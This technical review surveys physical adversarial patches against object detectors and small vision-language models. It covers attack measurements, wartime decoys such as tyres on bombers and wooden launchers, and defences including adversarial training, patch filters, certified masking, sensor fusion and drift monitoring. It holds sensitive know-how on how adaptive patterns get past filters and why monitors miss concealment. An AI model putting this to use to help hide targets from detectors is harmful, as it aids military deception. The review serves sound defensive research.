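*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, October 2026) is the newest broad test of crafted patterns. It compares six detectors, three with fixed classes and three that accept class names as text, with five vision-language models of at most about 3 billion parameters each. Vision-language models take an image and a written request and can answer with the coordinates of a box. Small versions are starting to replace detectors on robots and vehicles.

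The researchers made one square pattern for each model, using full knowledge of that model, and digitally placed it on the middle of a person. Each side of the square was half the length of the shorter side of the person's bounding box, which left the head and limbs in view. They tested the patterns on 331 images from the three collections they had used to make them, and on 999 street scenes from Waymo, a driving collection they had not used. Every image contained exactly one person.

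Their main measure is the conditional attack success rate. They first put a plain grey square where the pattern would go and kept only the images in which the model still found the person, with its box overlapping the true one by at least 0.5. The rate is the share of those images in which the model missed the person once the crafted pattern replaced the grey square. If a model finds 90 of 100 people behind grey squares and then misses 45 of those 90, the rate is 50%. This excludes people the model would have missed anyway and failures caused just by covering the chest.

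The failures fall into three groups. In an omission, the model returns no valid box. In a substitution, it returns a box that overlaps the pattern by at least 0.5. In a displacement, it returns a box that matches neither the person nor the pattern. The three rates add up to the attack success rate.

| Model | Attack success, familiar scenes | Of which no box | Attack success, driving scenes | Of which no box |
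|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed-class detectors* | | | | |
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| YOLO26s | 65.3% | 62.2% | 38.7% | 31.0% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 53.5% | 80.4% | 61.2% |
| *Detectors given class names as text* | | | | |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| GDINO-Tiny | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
| GDINO-Base | 54.9% | 29.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |
| *Vision-language models* | | | | |
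| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

(The "no box" columns give percentages of all the images counted for that model, so they can be subtracted from the success rates.)

Replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not reliably protect against crafted patterns, since results for detectors and vision-language models overlap widely. The kind of error depends more on the output format. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special marker, so a pattern that makes the marker unlikely removes the whole box. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce a box, so the pattern can only move it.

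On the driving scenes, attack success rose for five models and fell for six. InternVL3-2B's rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but the type of error also changed. Nearly all its failures on familiar scenes were omissions. On driving scenes, it returned a misplaced box in 29.5% of the images and a box on the pattern in 1.3%, together 87% of its failures. Software that receives such a box, for example to plan a vehicle's path, gets no sign that the box is wrong.

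The 35.4% also comes from a small and unusual group of images. InternVL3-2B found only 27.6% of the people in the driving scenes with no pattern present, and 305 of the 999 with a grey square. The attack caused 108 failures among those 305. A model that misses most pedestrians without an attack is unfit for the task whatever its attack success rate, and a rate measured on the few pedestrians it finds is hard to compare with the rate for a model that finds 90%.

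Liang and colleagues consider omissions safer because a system can detect that it has received no box. That is true if the system already has evidence that a person is there, for instance from tracking them a moment earlier. In a search for mines or vehicles, the output is empty both when the detector misses a target and when there is none, and an omission is the worst outcome. Some displaced boxes, by contrast, still cover much of the person and would lead a human reviewer to the right place. Qwen3-VL-2B's failure rate rises from 20.1% to 95.6% when the required overlap rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so many of its boxes are roughly right but imprecise.

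The wording of the request also affects the failure rate. With the pattern unchanged, InternVL3-2B had failure rates between 28.0% and 45.9% across three other ways of asking for the person. MiniCPM-V 4.6, the most robust model under its original request, failed on up to 42.7% of images when the request was worded differently. A buyer should test the exact request that the deployed system will use.

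These patterns are specific to the detectors they were made against, so an old pattern is a poor test of a new detector. One of the three familiar collections shows people wearing shirts with patterns that other researchers made against older detectors, and all 11 models still found at least 95% of the wearers. When Liang and colleagues added patterns made for the current models, YOLO11s, YOLO26s and InternVL3-2B failed on every image counted, although there were at most 41.

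The evaluation has two large gaps. Nobody printed or photographed a pattern, and the hider always had full knowledge of the model. The results compare how easily each model can be misled under those conditions but do not estimate how often a person in a printed shirt would escape detection on a street.

### Tyres on aircraft and wooden rocket launchers

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited this in 2024 as an example of a change that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. This fits the pattern of an unfamiliar appearance, because a person can still easily recognise the aircraft, but its wings no longer look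 as they do in the training images. The tyres also hide part of the wings, which may add to the difficulty.

Moore named no model and gave no error rate or number of images. Her remarks concern computer vision in general, whereas The War Zone's explanation concerns missiles that compare an infrared image with stored ones. Tyres may look different in infrared. Some observers thought the tyres gave physical protection against drones. The case is evidence that a senior official considered the weakness real, but not that tyres saved any aircraft.

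There is little controlled evidence on how detectors handle vehicles whose appearance has been changed. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a US Army technical note, Yu and Chopra examined how changing the look of two military vehicles made a classifier less accurate. They photographed 1/35-scale plastic models with a smartphone, so their results are preliminary and cannot be used to estimate an error rate for real vehicles.

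The wooden decoys in Ukraine fooled people. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones*, summarising a Washington Post report, describes wooden copies of rocket launchers that Russian drone crews took for valuable targets. The drones passed the positions to ships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official said that after a few weeks the decoys had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles.

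The count comes from the side that built the decoys. The report does not give the number of decoys on display or how many the drone crews ignored, so nobody can work out a success rate. It also contains no evidence about detectors. Still, a copy good enough to convince people watching through a drone's camera would probably also trigger a detector trained on similar pictures, and a human check of each alert would then give little protection.

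Better sensors and longer observation may help against such copies. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, argued in remarks quoted by The War Zone that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough, and that a good decoy must also imitate a real aircraft's sensor signature and the activity around it. A test on single photographs cannot measure that signature or activity.

### Why laboratory rates do not give field rates

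In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published patterns for hiding road signs on the sign-recognition systems of four popular commercial car models. The patterns had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, pattern and car, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on models that the attacker had no access to. Poor copies of the attacks cannot explain the difference, because the researchers had first reproduced them on research models with success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, close to or above the published ones.

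The other two combinations worked every time. The original paper had reported a laboratory success rate below 20% for one of them, which was far too low for that car. A laboratory success rate, whether high or low, does not establish whether an attack is a practical threat.

Part of the explanation is that once a car's system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, a pattern must therefore work at every moment when the system could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the pattern has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Real moments are not independent, since a pattern that works in one frame tends to work in the next, but hiding the sign throughout the approach is still harder than hiding it in a single frame. When Wang and colleagues took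 this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

The same memory also helps a decoy, because a false sign needs to register only once. One with a 10% chance of registering at each of ten independent moments has a 65% chance of registering at least once. Similarly, if a detector searches video for mines or vehicles and keeps every alert, repeated views would make real targets harder to hide but would also make decoys more likely to work.

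To measure a detector's performance in the field, a team has to have outsiders hide real targets on real ground, then run the complete system, including its cameras, tracking software and operators. Such trials are expensive and usually small. If the system finds 27 of 30 hidden vehicles, its measured recall is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 73% and 98%. The result also applies only to the disguises the hiders chose.

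## Making a detector more resistant before it is deployed

Once a developer knows which conditions and disguises defeat a detector, they can change how they train it, put a filter in front of it or add another sensor. Each option requires extra labelled images, computing time or hardware, or reduces accuracy on ordinary targets. How much an option helps against concealment depends heavily on whether whoever is trying to hide knows about it.

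### More varied images and altered copies

The most direct step is to photograph targets in more places, seasons and disguises. The mine and road results suggest that this helps more than enlarging the model, and it does not slow the finished detector. The expense comes from visiting the sites and drawing boxes around the targets.

Augmentation enlarges a small training set by adding altered copies of its images. A program might darken a photograph, rotate it or add artificial rain, and it reuses the boxes people have already drawn around objects. Training takes longer, but the detector runs at the same speed afterwards. However, the copies include only the changes the developer thought of.

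In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of altered image one after another to measure what each contributed. They had 780 training images from a fixed camera above a side street and 63 later images from the same camera for testing. They first made ten copies of each training image with random changes in light or artificial rain, snow, fog or autumn colours. Then they placed squares of random pixels on the cars so that the detector would learn to recognise a car with something on its roof. In a further phase of training, they blacked out everything outside the boxes around the cars to stop the detector relying on the background. In the last phase, they mixed these images with ordinary ones.

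The table gives the detector's average score for real cars. The uninformed hider didn't know about the new training and computed a roof pattern using an earlier model. The informed hider computed one using the finished detector.

| Training images | Score, bare cars | Score, uninformed hider | Score, informed hider | AP, bare cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
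| With weather copies | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| With random squares as well | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| With a black-background phase as well | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| With the mixed phase as well | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Weather copies raised the score for bare cars from 0.89 to 0.96, but against an informed hider the score rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. Most of the improvement to 0.62 came from the random squares and black backgrounds. The black backgrounds also caused many false alarms until the mixed phase corrected them, which explains the dip in AP to 0.64.

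Against the informed hider, the detector trained with weather copies alone had an AP of 0.95, although the average score was 0.14. The cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture, so a threshold far below the usual 0.5 would have recovered many of them on this street. In unfamiliar places, such a low threshold might produce many false alarms.

The team also printed patterns and fixed them to real cars. The average score was 0.75 with the full method and 0.38 with weather copies alone. But the full method did worse on a change missing from training. When the team filmed palm-sized toy cars in fast motion, bare cars scored 0.65 with the full method and 0.95 with weather copies alone. A stronger version of the informed attack lowered the full method's score on the street from 0.62 to 0.48, just under the usual threshold.

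### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training replaces random squares with changes computed to do the most damage to the detector in its current state. The developer looks for the parameters

θ* = arg min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ Δ) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct boxes and classes, f_θ the detector with parameters θ, and L the loss. Δ is the set of changes δ that the hider may make, for example any pattern inside a small square. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change to one image. E averages this loss over the training images, and the outer minimum selects the parameters that make the average lowest.

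The training program approximates the inner maximum by repeatedly calculating how the loss responds to each pixel in the allowed area and shifting those pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Then it adjusts the detector's parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. With ten rounds of pixel changes, each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as usual, but the finished detector runs at its normal speed.

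*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation and trains the detector against a wider range of changes. For about half of the labelled objects, it picks a random spot near the middle of the object's box and marks out a square with sides 28% as long as the box's diagonal. It divides the square into 64 parts and keeps the 32 where a change would affect the loss most. On a person 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, the square covers 20% of the box and the retained parts cover 10%. Pixels in those parts may change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. The method also changes every pixel in the image by up to 1.6%, too little for a person to notice. A single calculation then gives the updates for both the pattern and the detector.

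A Faster R-CNN detector's AP on photographs of people without patterns was 96.2 after ordinary training and 95.4 after PBCAT. Li and colleagues then attacked each detector with full knowledge of its parameters. Against a square pattern, AP was 37.3 after ordinary training and 77.6 after PBCAT. Against two kinds of patterned clothing, PBCAT raised AP from 0.2 to 60.2 and from 0.3 to 56.4, although the training had included no such clothing. Training with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier method that used only faint changes across the whole image.

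Those faint changes were essential. Training with square patterns alone gave an AP of 35.4 against square patterns, slightly worse than no defence, and less than 2 against the clothing. Enlarging the squares beyond a certain size made the detector less resistant. The researchers suspect that a large, strong pattern destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from what remains.

The gain also varies between detectors. For FCOS, a one-pass detector, PBCAT raised AP against the square pattern only from 53.9 to 58.0, while the earlier method lowered it to 29.9. PBCAT also needs a backbone already trained on attacked images. The team left out YOLO detectors, the most common type in the mine benchmark, because no such backbone was available for them. A small collection of images is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on their 780 street images, found it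 highly unstable and used random squares instead.

PBCAT's results show that adversarial training reduces the damage from a new pattern computed against the strengthened detector, but it does not eliminate that damage. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers trained YOLOv10 on one pattern, computed another against the resulting detector, and trained again, repeating this for several rounds. Later patterns did more damage than the first, but detectors from later rounds also performed better than those from earlier ones. Each strengthened detector tested against a still newer pattern regained only part of the accuracy it had with a plain grey square.

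### Filters that find and cover a pattern

A filter cleans the image before it reaches the detector, which stays unchanged. The filter searches for an area that resembles a crafted pattern and covers or blurs that area. Some filters use a second neural network trained on examples of such patterns. Others apply a fixed rule, such as looking for unusually sharp changes in brightness, or compare the image with a learned model of ordinary scenes.

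*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering nine filters and two certified methods. Its dataset has 94,000 images with 94 patterns, made using 13 kinds of attack on 11 detectors. In the main test the hider knew the detector's parameters but did not design the pattern to get past the filter. With no defence, AP on people averaged 30.7.

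| Filter | How it finds the pattern | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Model of ordinary images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Outlines suspicious areas | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Trained pattern detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Sharp changes in brightness | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | Trained pattern detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Outlines suspicious areas | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Areas of high complexity | 58.9 | 19.0 |
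| Zmask | Unusual activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Model of ordinary images | 56.2 | 12.0 |

Three filters averaged about 76, but PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. NutNet was among the fastest and had the best worst-case result, but it slightly lowered the AP of YOLOv7, the detector the patterns affected least, from 65.1 to 63.7.

How accurately a filter located the pattern did not predict how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard located patterns best, but NutNet gave the best protection with only average accuracy at locating them. Against one kind of pattern, the areas PAD covered overlapped the true pattern by 21%, compared with 49% for NAPGuard, yet the detector's average precision (AP) was 72.8 with PAD and 68.2 with NAPGuard. A filter only has to disrupt enough of the pattern to stop it working, and covering some extra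 background does little harm, though covering the target is much worse. On 540 phone images of printed patterns, PAD fell behind many other filters because it tended to mistake people for patterns.

Filters helped least against patterns that resemble ordinary pictures. Without a filter, AP against two kinds of these patterns was already 73.5 and 71.2, and the best filter added only 10 to 13 points. The patterns that filters handled worst were therefore also among the least harmful. Zheng and colleagues retrained three filters on their larger collection and tested them on patterns from outside it. Against one of these patterns, retraining raised AP from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with Ad-YOLO.

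Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied this problem of unfamiliar patterns. In their system, a pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier trained on such numbers labels the whole image as patterned or clean. Accuracy was about 99% when training and testing used the same pattern. When the researchers trained on one of ten patterns and tested on the other nine, the best version averaged 79.9% on one photograph collection and 76.9% on another. Random noise in the images lowered accuracy by another 5 or 6 points. Common kinds of augmentation made little difference; accuracy was between 83% and 86% with or without them.

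A warning of this kind does not locate the pattern or recover the missed target. The published accuracy does not separate false warnings from missed patterns, but if one clean image in five triggered a warning, 10,000 clean images would lead to about 2,000 needless checks. Other researchers had computed the ten patterns against image classifiers, and the patterns barely affected detectors, lowering Faster R-CNN's mAP from 36.9 to 33.6. How well the system recognises patterns computed against detectors is still unknown.

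### When the hider knows about the filter

In an adaptive attack, the hider designs the pattern with knowledge of the defence. If the defence is a filter, the hider tries to fool both the filter and the detector, since a pattern that the filter misses reaches the detector intact. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could get past many of the filters. PAD resisted them relatively well, while SAC was easily defeated. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, although it had done far better in the main test.

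The researchers attribute PAD's resistance to the large, complex model it uses and DIFFender's to its randomness, both of which make an effective pattern hard to compute. This protection is limited, because a hider with more computing time or a better method may still find one.

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called ASD, which compares the brightness of neighbouring areas at several scales and blurs places where the contrast is unusually high. AP was 83.8 against a square pattern made without knowledge of the filter, but 58.8 against an adaptive attack that kept the pattern's contrast low.

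They then added the filter to a detector trained on faint changes, the earlier method that Li and colleagues had compared with PBCAT. That training alone gave an AP of 55.5, and the combination gave 88.0 against the strongest of three adaptive attacks. The two defences complement each other because the trained detector resists faint patterns, so the hider needs a stronger one, which the filter can find more easily.

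The table brings together results from both teams for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attack.

| Defence | No pattern | Square pattern | Patterned clothing | Camouflage-style clothing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Li and colleagues |
| LGS filter | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | Li and colleagues |
| NAPGuard filter | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | Li and colleagues |
| Jedi filter | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | Li and colleagues |
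| ASD filter | 96.3 | 58.8 | 15.9 | 4.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Training on faint changes | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 | Li and colleagues |
| PBCAT training | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 | Li and colleagues |
| ASD filter and training on faint changes | 96.1 | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 | Zhang and colleagues |

No filter alone gave useful protection against the clothing, and the detector did worse against the square pattern with LGS than with no filter. Tests on driving images in *AdROD* (2026) suggest a similar weakness, since LGS and Jedi did worse against smooth patterns. A buyer who sees only results for an uninformed hider could easily choose the wrong defence.

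Zhang and colleagues prove only part of the argument for their combination. They show that a faint change to the pixels always has low contrast by the filter's measure. The argument also needs the converse, that every low-contrast pattern is a faint change, which is false. A large area of one flat colour has no contrast within it but can differ greatly from what it covers. The support for the combination therefore comes from the attacks that the team tried.

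The combination raised processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, which cut the speed from about 44 images per second to 18. A simpler version took 23.3 milliseconds and gave an AP of 78.9 against the square pattern. On COCO's everyday photographs, the full version lowered mAP from 0.374 to 0.349.

The choice of detector can matter as much as the defence. RF-DETR, which did best on unfamiliar ground in the mine benchmark, scored 72.7 against the square pattern with no defence, while Faster R-CNN scored 37.0. Adding the ASD filter raised RF-DETR's score to 89.2. These results cover only one kind of attack, so they are weak evidence that RF-DETR resists concealment in general.

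### Certified methods

A certified method guarantees a result against every pattern within stated limits, including patterns nobody has invented yet. Such a method usually covers parts of the image systematically. Suppose an image is 400 pixels square and the hider may add one pattern of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Placing a mask of 150 by 150 pixels in six positions across and six down gives 36 masked copies of the image. Wherever the pattern is, the mask covers it completely in at least one copy.

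The system runs the detector on every copy and accepts a target that it finds in any of them. If the detector finds a vehicle in all 36 copies of a clean image, no single pattern within the limit can hide that vehicle. The mask in one copy will always cover the whole pattern, so the detector's output for that copy is the same as it would be without the pattern. This holds even if the hider knows everything about the system. The certified score is the share of targets that the detector finds in all 36 copies of a clean image.

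This method slows detection. At 22.5 milliseconds per run, 36 copies take about 0.8 seconds. If the hider may use two patterns, the system has to try masks in pairs, which makes 666 combinations. The guarantee also does not hold if the pattern is larger than the developer assumed. *CertMask* (2025) needs fewer masks but leaves patterns of unknown size to future work.

Small targets are a more basic problem. If the pattern lies on top of a mine 40 pixels wide, any mask that covers the whole pattern may also cover the mine. *AdROD* reports that ObjectSeeker, a certified method for detectors, is less effective when the pattern overlaps the target. The method suits large vehicles or people close to the camera better than mines in drone photographs.

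*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker improved certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods, with a loss of about 1% on clean images. It did less well than the best filters in the 2025 comparison. Against a single pattern on YOLOv3, AP was 32.2 with no defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker, 68.5 with DetectorGuard (the other certified method) and 87.4 with NutNet. With two patterns, ObjectSeeker still scored 68.9. However, this test used only one published attack. A filter's score can fall much further when a hider designs a pattern against it, whereas a certified share is guaranteed for any pattern within the limits.

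Some certified methods raise an alarm instead of recovering the right answer. They compare a classifier's labels for masked copies of an image and treat disagreement as a sign of tampering. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to two kinds of image that earlier methods could not certify, those that the model mislabels anyway and those whose masked copies receive different labels. Alarm methods would suit a team that can have a person check every suspicious image.

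### Additional sensors

A pattern that changes how a vehicle looks may leave its heat or radar reflection unchanged. A second sensor can therefore supply unaltered evidence, but it requires more equipment and a new set of labelled images. The developer also has to decide how to combine the sensors, and the rule that best finds hidden targets is poor at rejecting decoys.

In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 100 targets, paint might cut the visible-light detector's recall to 50%, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A second detector uses a sensor that the paint does not affect. It has 90% recall and the same false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. If an alert from either detector counts, recall is 95%, but false alerts rise from 99 to about 197. If both must agree, about one false alert remains, but recall drops to 45%. Requiring agreement also rejects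 any decoy that fools only one sensor, but a target can then escape detection by fooling just one.

Radar is the best-known way of checking for decoys. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out microwaves and builds an image from the reflections, which depend on a target's material, shape and internal structure. A wooden decoy tank that looks real in a photograph can therefore look wrong on radar. *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* (2026), by the satellite-radar company ICEYE, describes a June 2026 exercise in which the Danish armed forces tested decoys and concealment against the company's satellites. Some of the decoys were metal and built to imitate the radar reflection of real equipment. ICEYE quotes the commander of Denmark's air and space force, who said the company had shown that targets can be distinguished by day and night.

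This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and ICEYE doesn't report the number of decoys, the share correctly identified, the false-alarm rate or how the metal decoys fared. The physical reasoning is sound for wooden or inflatable decoys but much less reassuring for metal ones. The company says success also depends on image quality, repeated passes at different angles and well-trained recognition software, so a single radar image may not be enough to tell a decoy from a real target. The exercise also helped the hiders, giving the Danish forces data to improve their protective methods.

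*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) provides controlled measurements for a different pair of sensors, visible light and infrared. It tests attacks on detectors that combine the two kinds of image. On drone images of vehicles, a combined YOLOv8 detector had an mAP@50 of 84 with clean images, between 61 and 81 under earlier attacks, and 20 under the paper's new attack. By the paper's strict measure of success, the new attack worked on 78.4% of targets with no defence and on 52.1% after adversarial training. Two methods of cleaning the data helped little, leaving success rates of 73.3% and 74.5%.

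Zhu and colleagues altered image files and did not test real vehicles, so it is uncertain whether anyone could produce the same effect on a physical target. Their result does not contradict the Danish exercise, because it concerns hiding from a visible-infrared detector, while the exercise concerned radar and included decoys. But a developer cannot assume that a second sensor makes a detector safe. The combined detector needs the same tests against an informed hider as a single-camera detector, and it should also be tested with the hider interfering with only one sensor.

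## Noticing a decline when the images have no labels

Operators of a deployed detector receive many images but almost no labels, so they cannot compute its recall or precision directly. Instead, they watch its inputs and outputs for signs that accuracy has fallen, which is called drift monitoring. They can compare recent images with the training images, estimate accuracy from the detector's own behaviour, or pay people to label a random sample. Software can run the first two methods continuously at little cost, but both can miss concealment almost entirely. Labelling costs much more, but it measures recall on the targets that people can see in the images.

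### Comparing recent images with the training images

A drift test checks whether two batches of images could plausibly have come from the same source. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of the procedure. A program first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, such as the ten class probabilities that a classifier gives it. For each number, it then compares a reference batch with a recent batch, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

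D = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of images in a batch with a value of z or less. If 30% of the reference images and 55% of the recent ones have a value of 0.4 or less, D is at least 0.25. The program reports a shift if chance would rarely produce a D this large. Testing ten numbers gives ten chances of a false alarm, so the program divides the usual 5% limit by ten.

The researchers tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs, to which they added noise, rotations and other changes. With 1,000 recent images, the best version detected 84% of the shifts when every image had changed, and 54% when only a tenth had. With 100 images, the figures were 64% and 25%. The test also flagged harmless changes. It correctly detected that photographs of objects from new angles differed from the old ones, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs.

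Video makes false alarms more likely. In *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues found that a standard test could not distinguish ordinary new footage from footage in fog or darkness. Successive frames are so similar that a short clip covers only a small part of the range in the training images, and the test flags this as a shift. The team therefore compared new images only with their nearest neighbours in the training set. The table shows how often this version raised an alarm.

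| Recent images | Ordinary footage | Mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 16.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12.1% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 8.1% | 99.9% | 100% |

With 1,000 images, the test raised more alarms on ordinary footage than on mildly shifted footage, although the mild shift lowered the detector's accuracy. At one image per second, 2,500 images take about 42 minutes to collect. The real delay could be longer, because the team drew its samples at random from whole sets of footage, and consecutive images contain less information than the same number drawn at random.

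In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (February 2026) describe a monitor that responds only to image quality. They trained a small network beside the detector to give similar outputs for images damaged in the same way, whatever the images show. An image's score is the distance between the network's output for it and the average output for clean images. Operators use clean images to set an alarm threshold that gives a false-alarm rate they can accept.

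The team measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen degraded image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On COCO photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, their method's AUROC was 0.89 for the mildest damage and 0.97 for the most severe. The best monitor based on the detector's own confidence reached 0.78 on the most severe damage. Results were similar on five other collections of road and drone images.

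Real snow, rain and fog in three driving datasets were harder, with AUROC between 0.64 and 0.91. Adding artificial weather to the monitor's training raised the range to 0.72–0.97. A high score still doesn't show that the detector is failing, since the detector may find every car in a slightly blurred image.

### Estimating accuracy from the detector's own behaviour

Average thresholded confidence estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images from its confidence scores. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They start with labelled images from familiar conditions. If the classifier is right on 850 of 1,000, they choose the confidence level that exactly 850 images exceed, say 0.72. If only 600 of 1,000 new images exceed 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 60%. On shifts that included image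 corruption and new subgroups of known classes, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a mine detector starts receiving twice as many images of pale round shapes. There may be more mines, or the new site may have more round stones. The images could look the same in both cases, but most alerts would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. Any estimate made without labels therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed.

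Detectors need different methods because a missed object has no confidence score to count. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2021), by Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, describes a second network trained to recognise images on which a Faster R-CNN detector does badly. They ran the detector on labelled driving images, calculated its mAP on each image and marked the lowest-scoring share as failures. The second network then learned to predict these failures from the detector's internal values. Missed cars and people lower an image's mAP, so this method accounts for misses, at least those that resemble misses in its training images.

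The researchers used two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD. AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and between 0.59 and 0.86 when they came from different ones. In the weakest case, the network flagged 81% of the bad frames, but with an AUROC of only 0.59, it probably flagged more than half of the good frames as well.

Another approach measures how stable the boxes are. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, run the detector twice on each image, the second time with some of its internal values randomly set to zero. They match the boxes from the two runs and average their overlap. If the boxes barely move, the detector is usually accurate. To estimate mAP from this overlap, the researchers fit a straight line to results from labelled images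 altered in brightness, sharpness and other ways.

They tested this on ten collections of vehicle images and nine of pedestrians, each time fitting the line without the collection being tested. The average error was 2.25 mAP points for vehicles, compared with 4.46 for average thresholded confidence adapted to boxes. For pedestrians it was 3.29, hardly better than the 3.42 of a simple measure of the detector's uncertainty. The method needs at least about 50 images, and it can fail if the detector misses nearly everything, because that leaves too few boxes to compare.

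The result also depends on which altered images are used to fit the line. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) repeated the vehicle test with the same type of detector and got an error of 3.11 points. When they instead fitted the line to images with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage, the error rose to 13.50. Their method compares each final box with the overlapping boxes that the clean-up step deleted. Its errors were 2.99 and 6.57 points, and it needs only one run of the detector.

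These detector methods all estimate mAP, not recall at the operator's threshold. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (November 2026), Becker, Weiss and Hübner instead predicted recall, precision and false alarms at every threshold from a single unlabelled image. They applied 17 kinds of artificial damage to labelled photographs of people, measured how a YOLOv10 detector performed under each, and trained a small network to predict those results from the detector's internal values.

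On 1,650 new photographs, each in 52 versions, the average error in the predicted precision-recall curve was 0.054, compared with 0.128 for a fixed prediction that ignored the image. Adjusting the threshold for each image raised recall from 51% to 57% but lowered precision from 89% to 80%. In 4 of the 18 conditions, the network's predicted curves were worse than the fixed prediction. Thresholds based on its raw predictions of false alarms produced more false alarms than permitted in about ten of the conditions. Correcting the predictions with labelled images solved this for the conditions tested, but may not for others.

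### Why concealment escapes these monitors

None of these teams tested their detector monitors on concealed targets. *Failing Loudly* came closest, by testing on images altered digitally to fool a classifier. Given 1,000 recent images, the best test detected a change in 83% of these cases, but the researchers had altered at least a tenth of the images each time. They say they do not offer the method as a defence against adversaries.

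In real searches, concealment affects far fewer images. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 images hold a target and the detector finds 90 of them. If an opponent disguises half of the targets well enough to escape detection, only 50 images change, or 0.5% of the input. The detector finds 45 of the 50 undisguised targets and none of the disguised ones, so recall falls from 90% to 45%.

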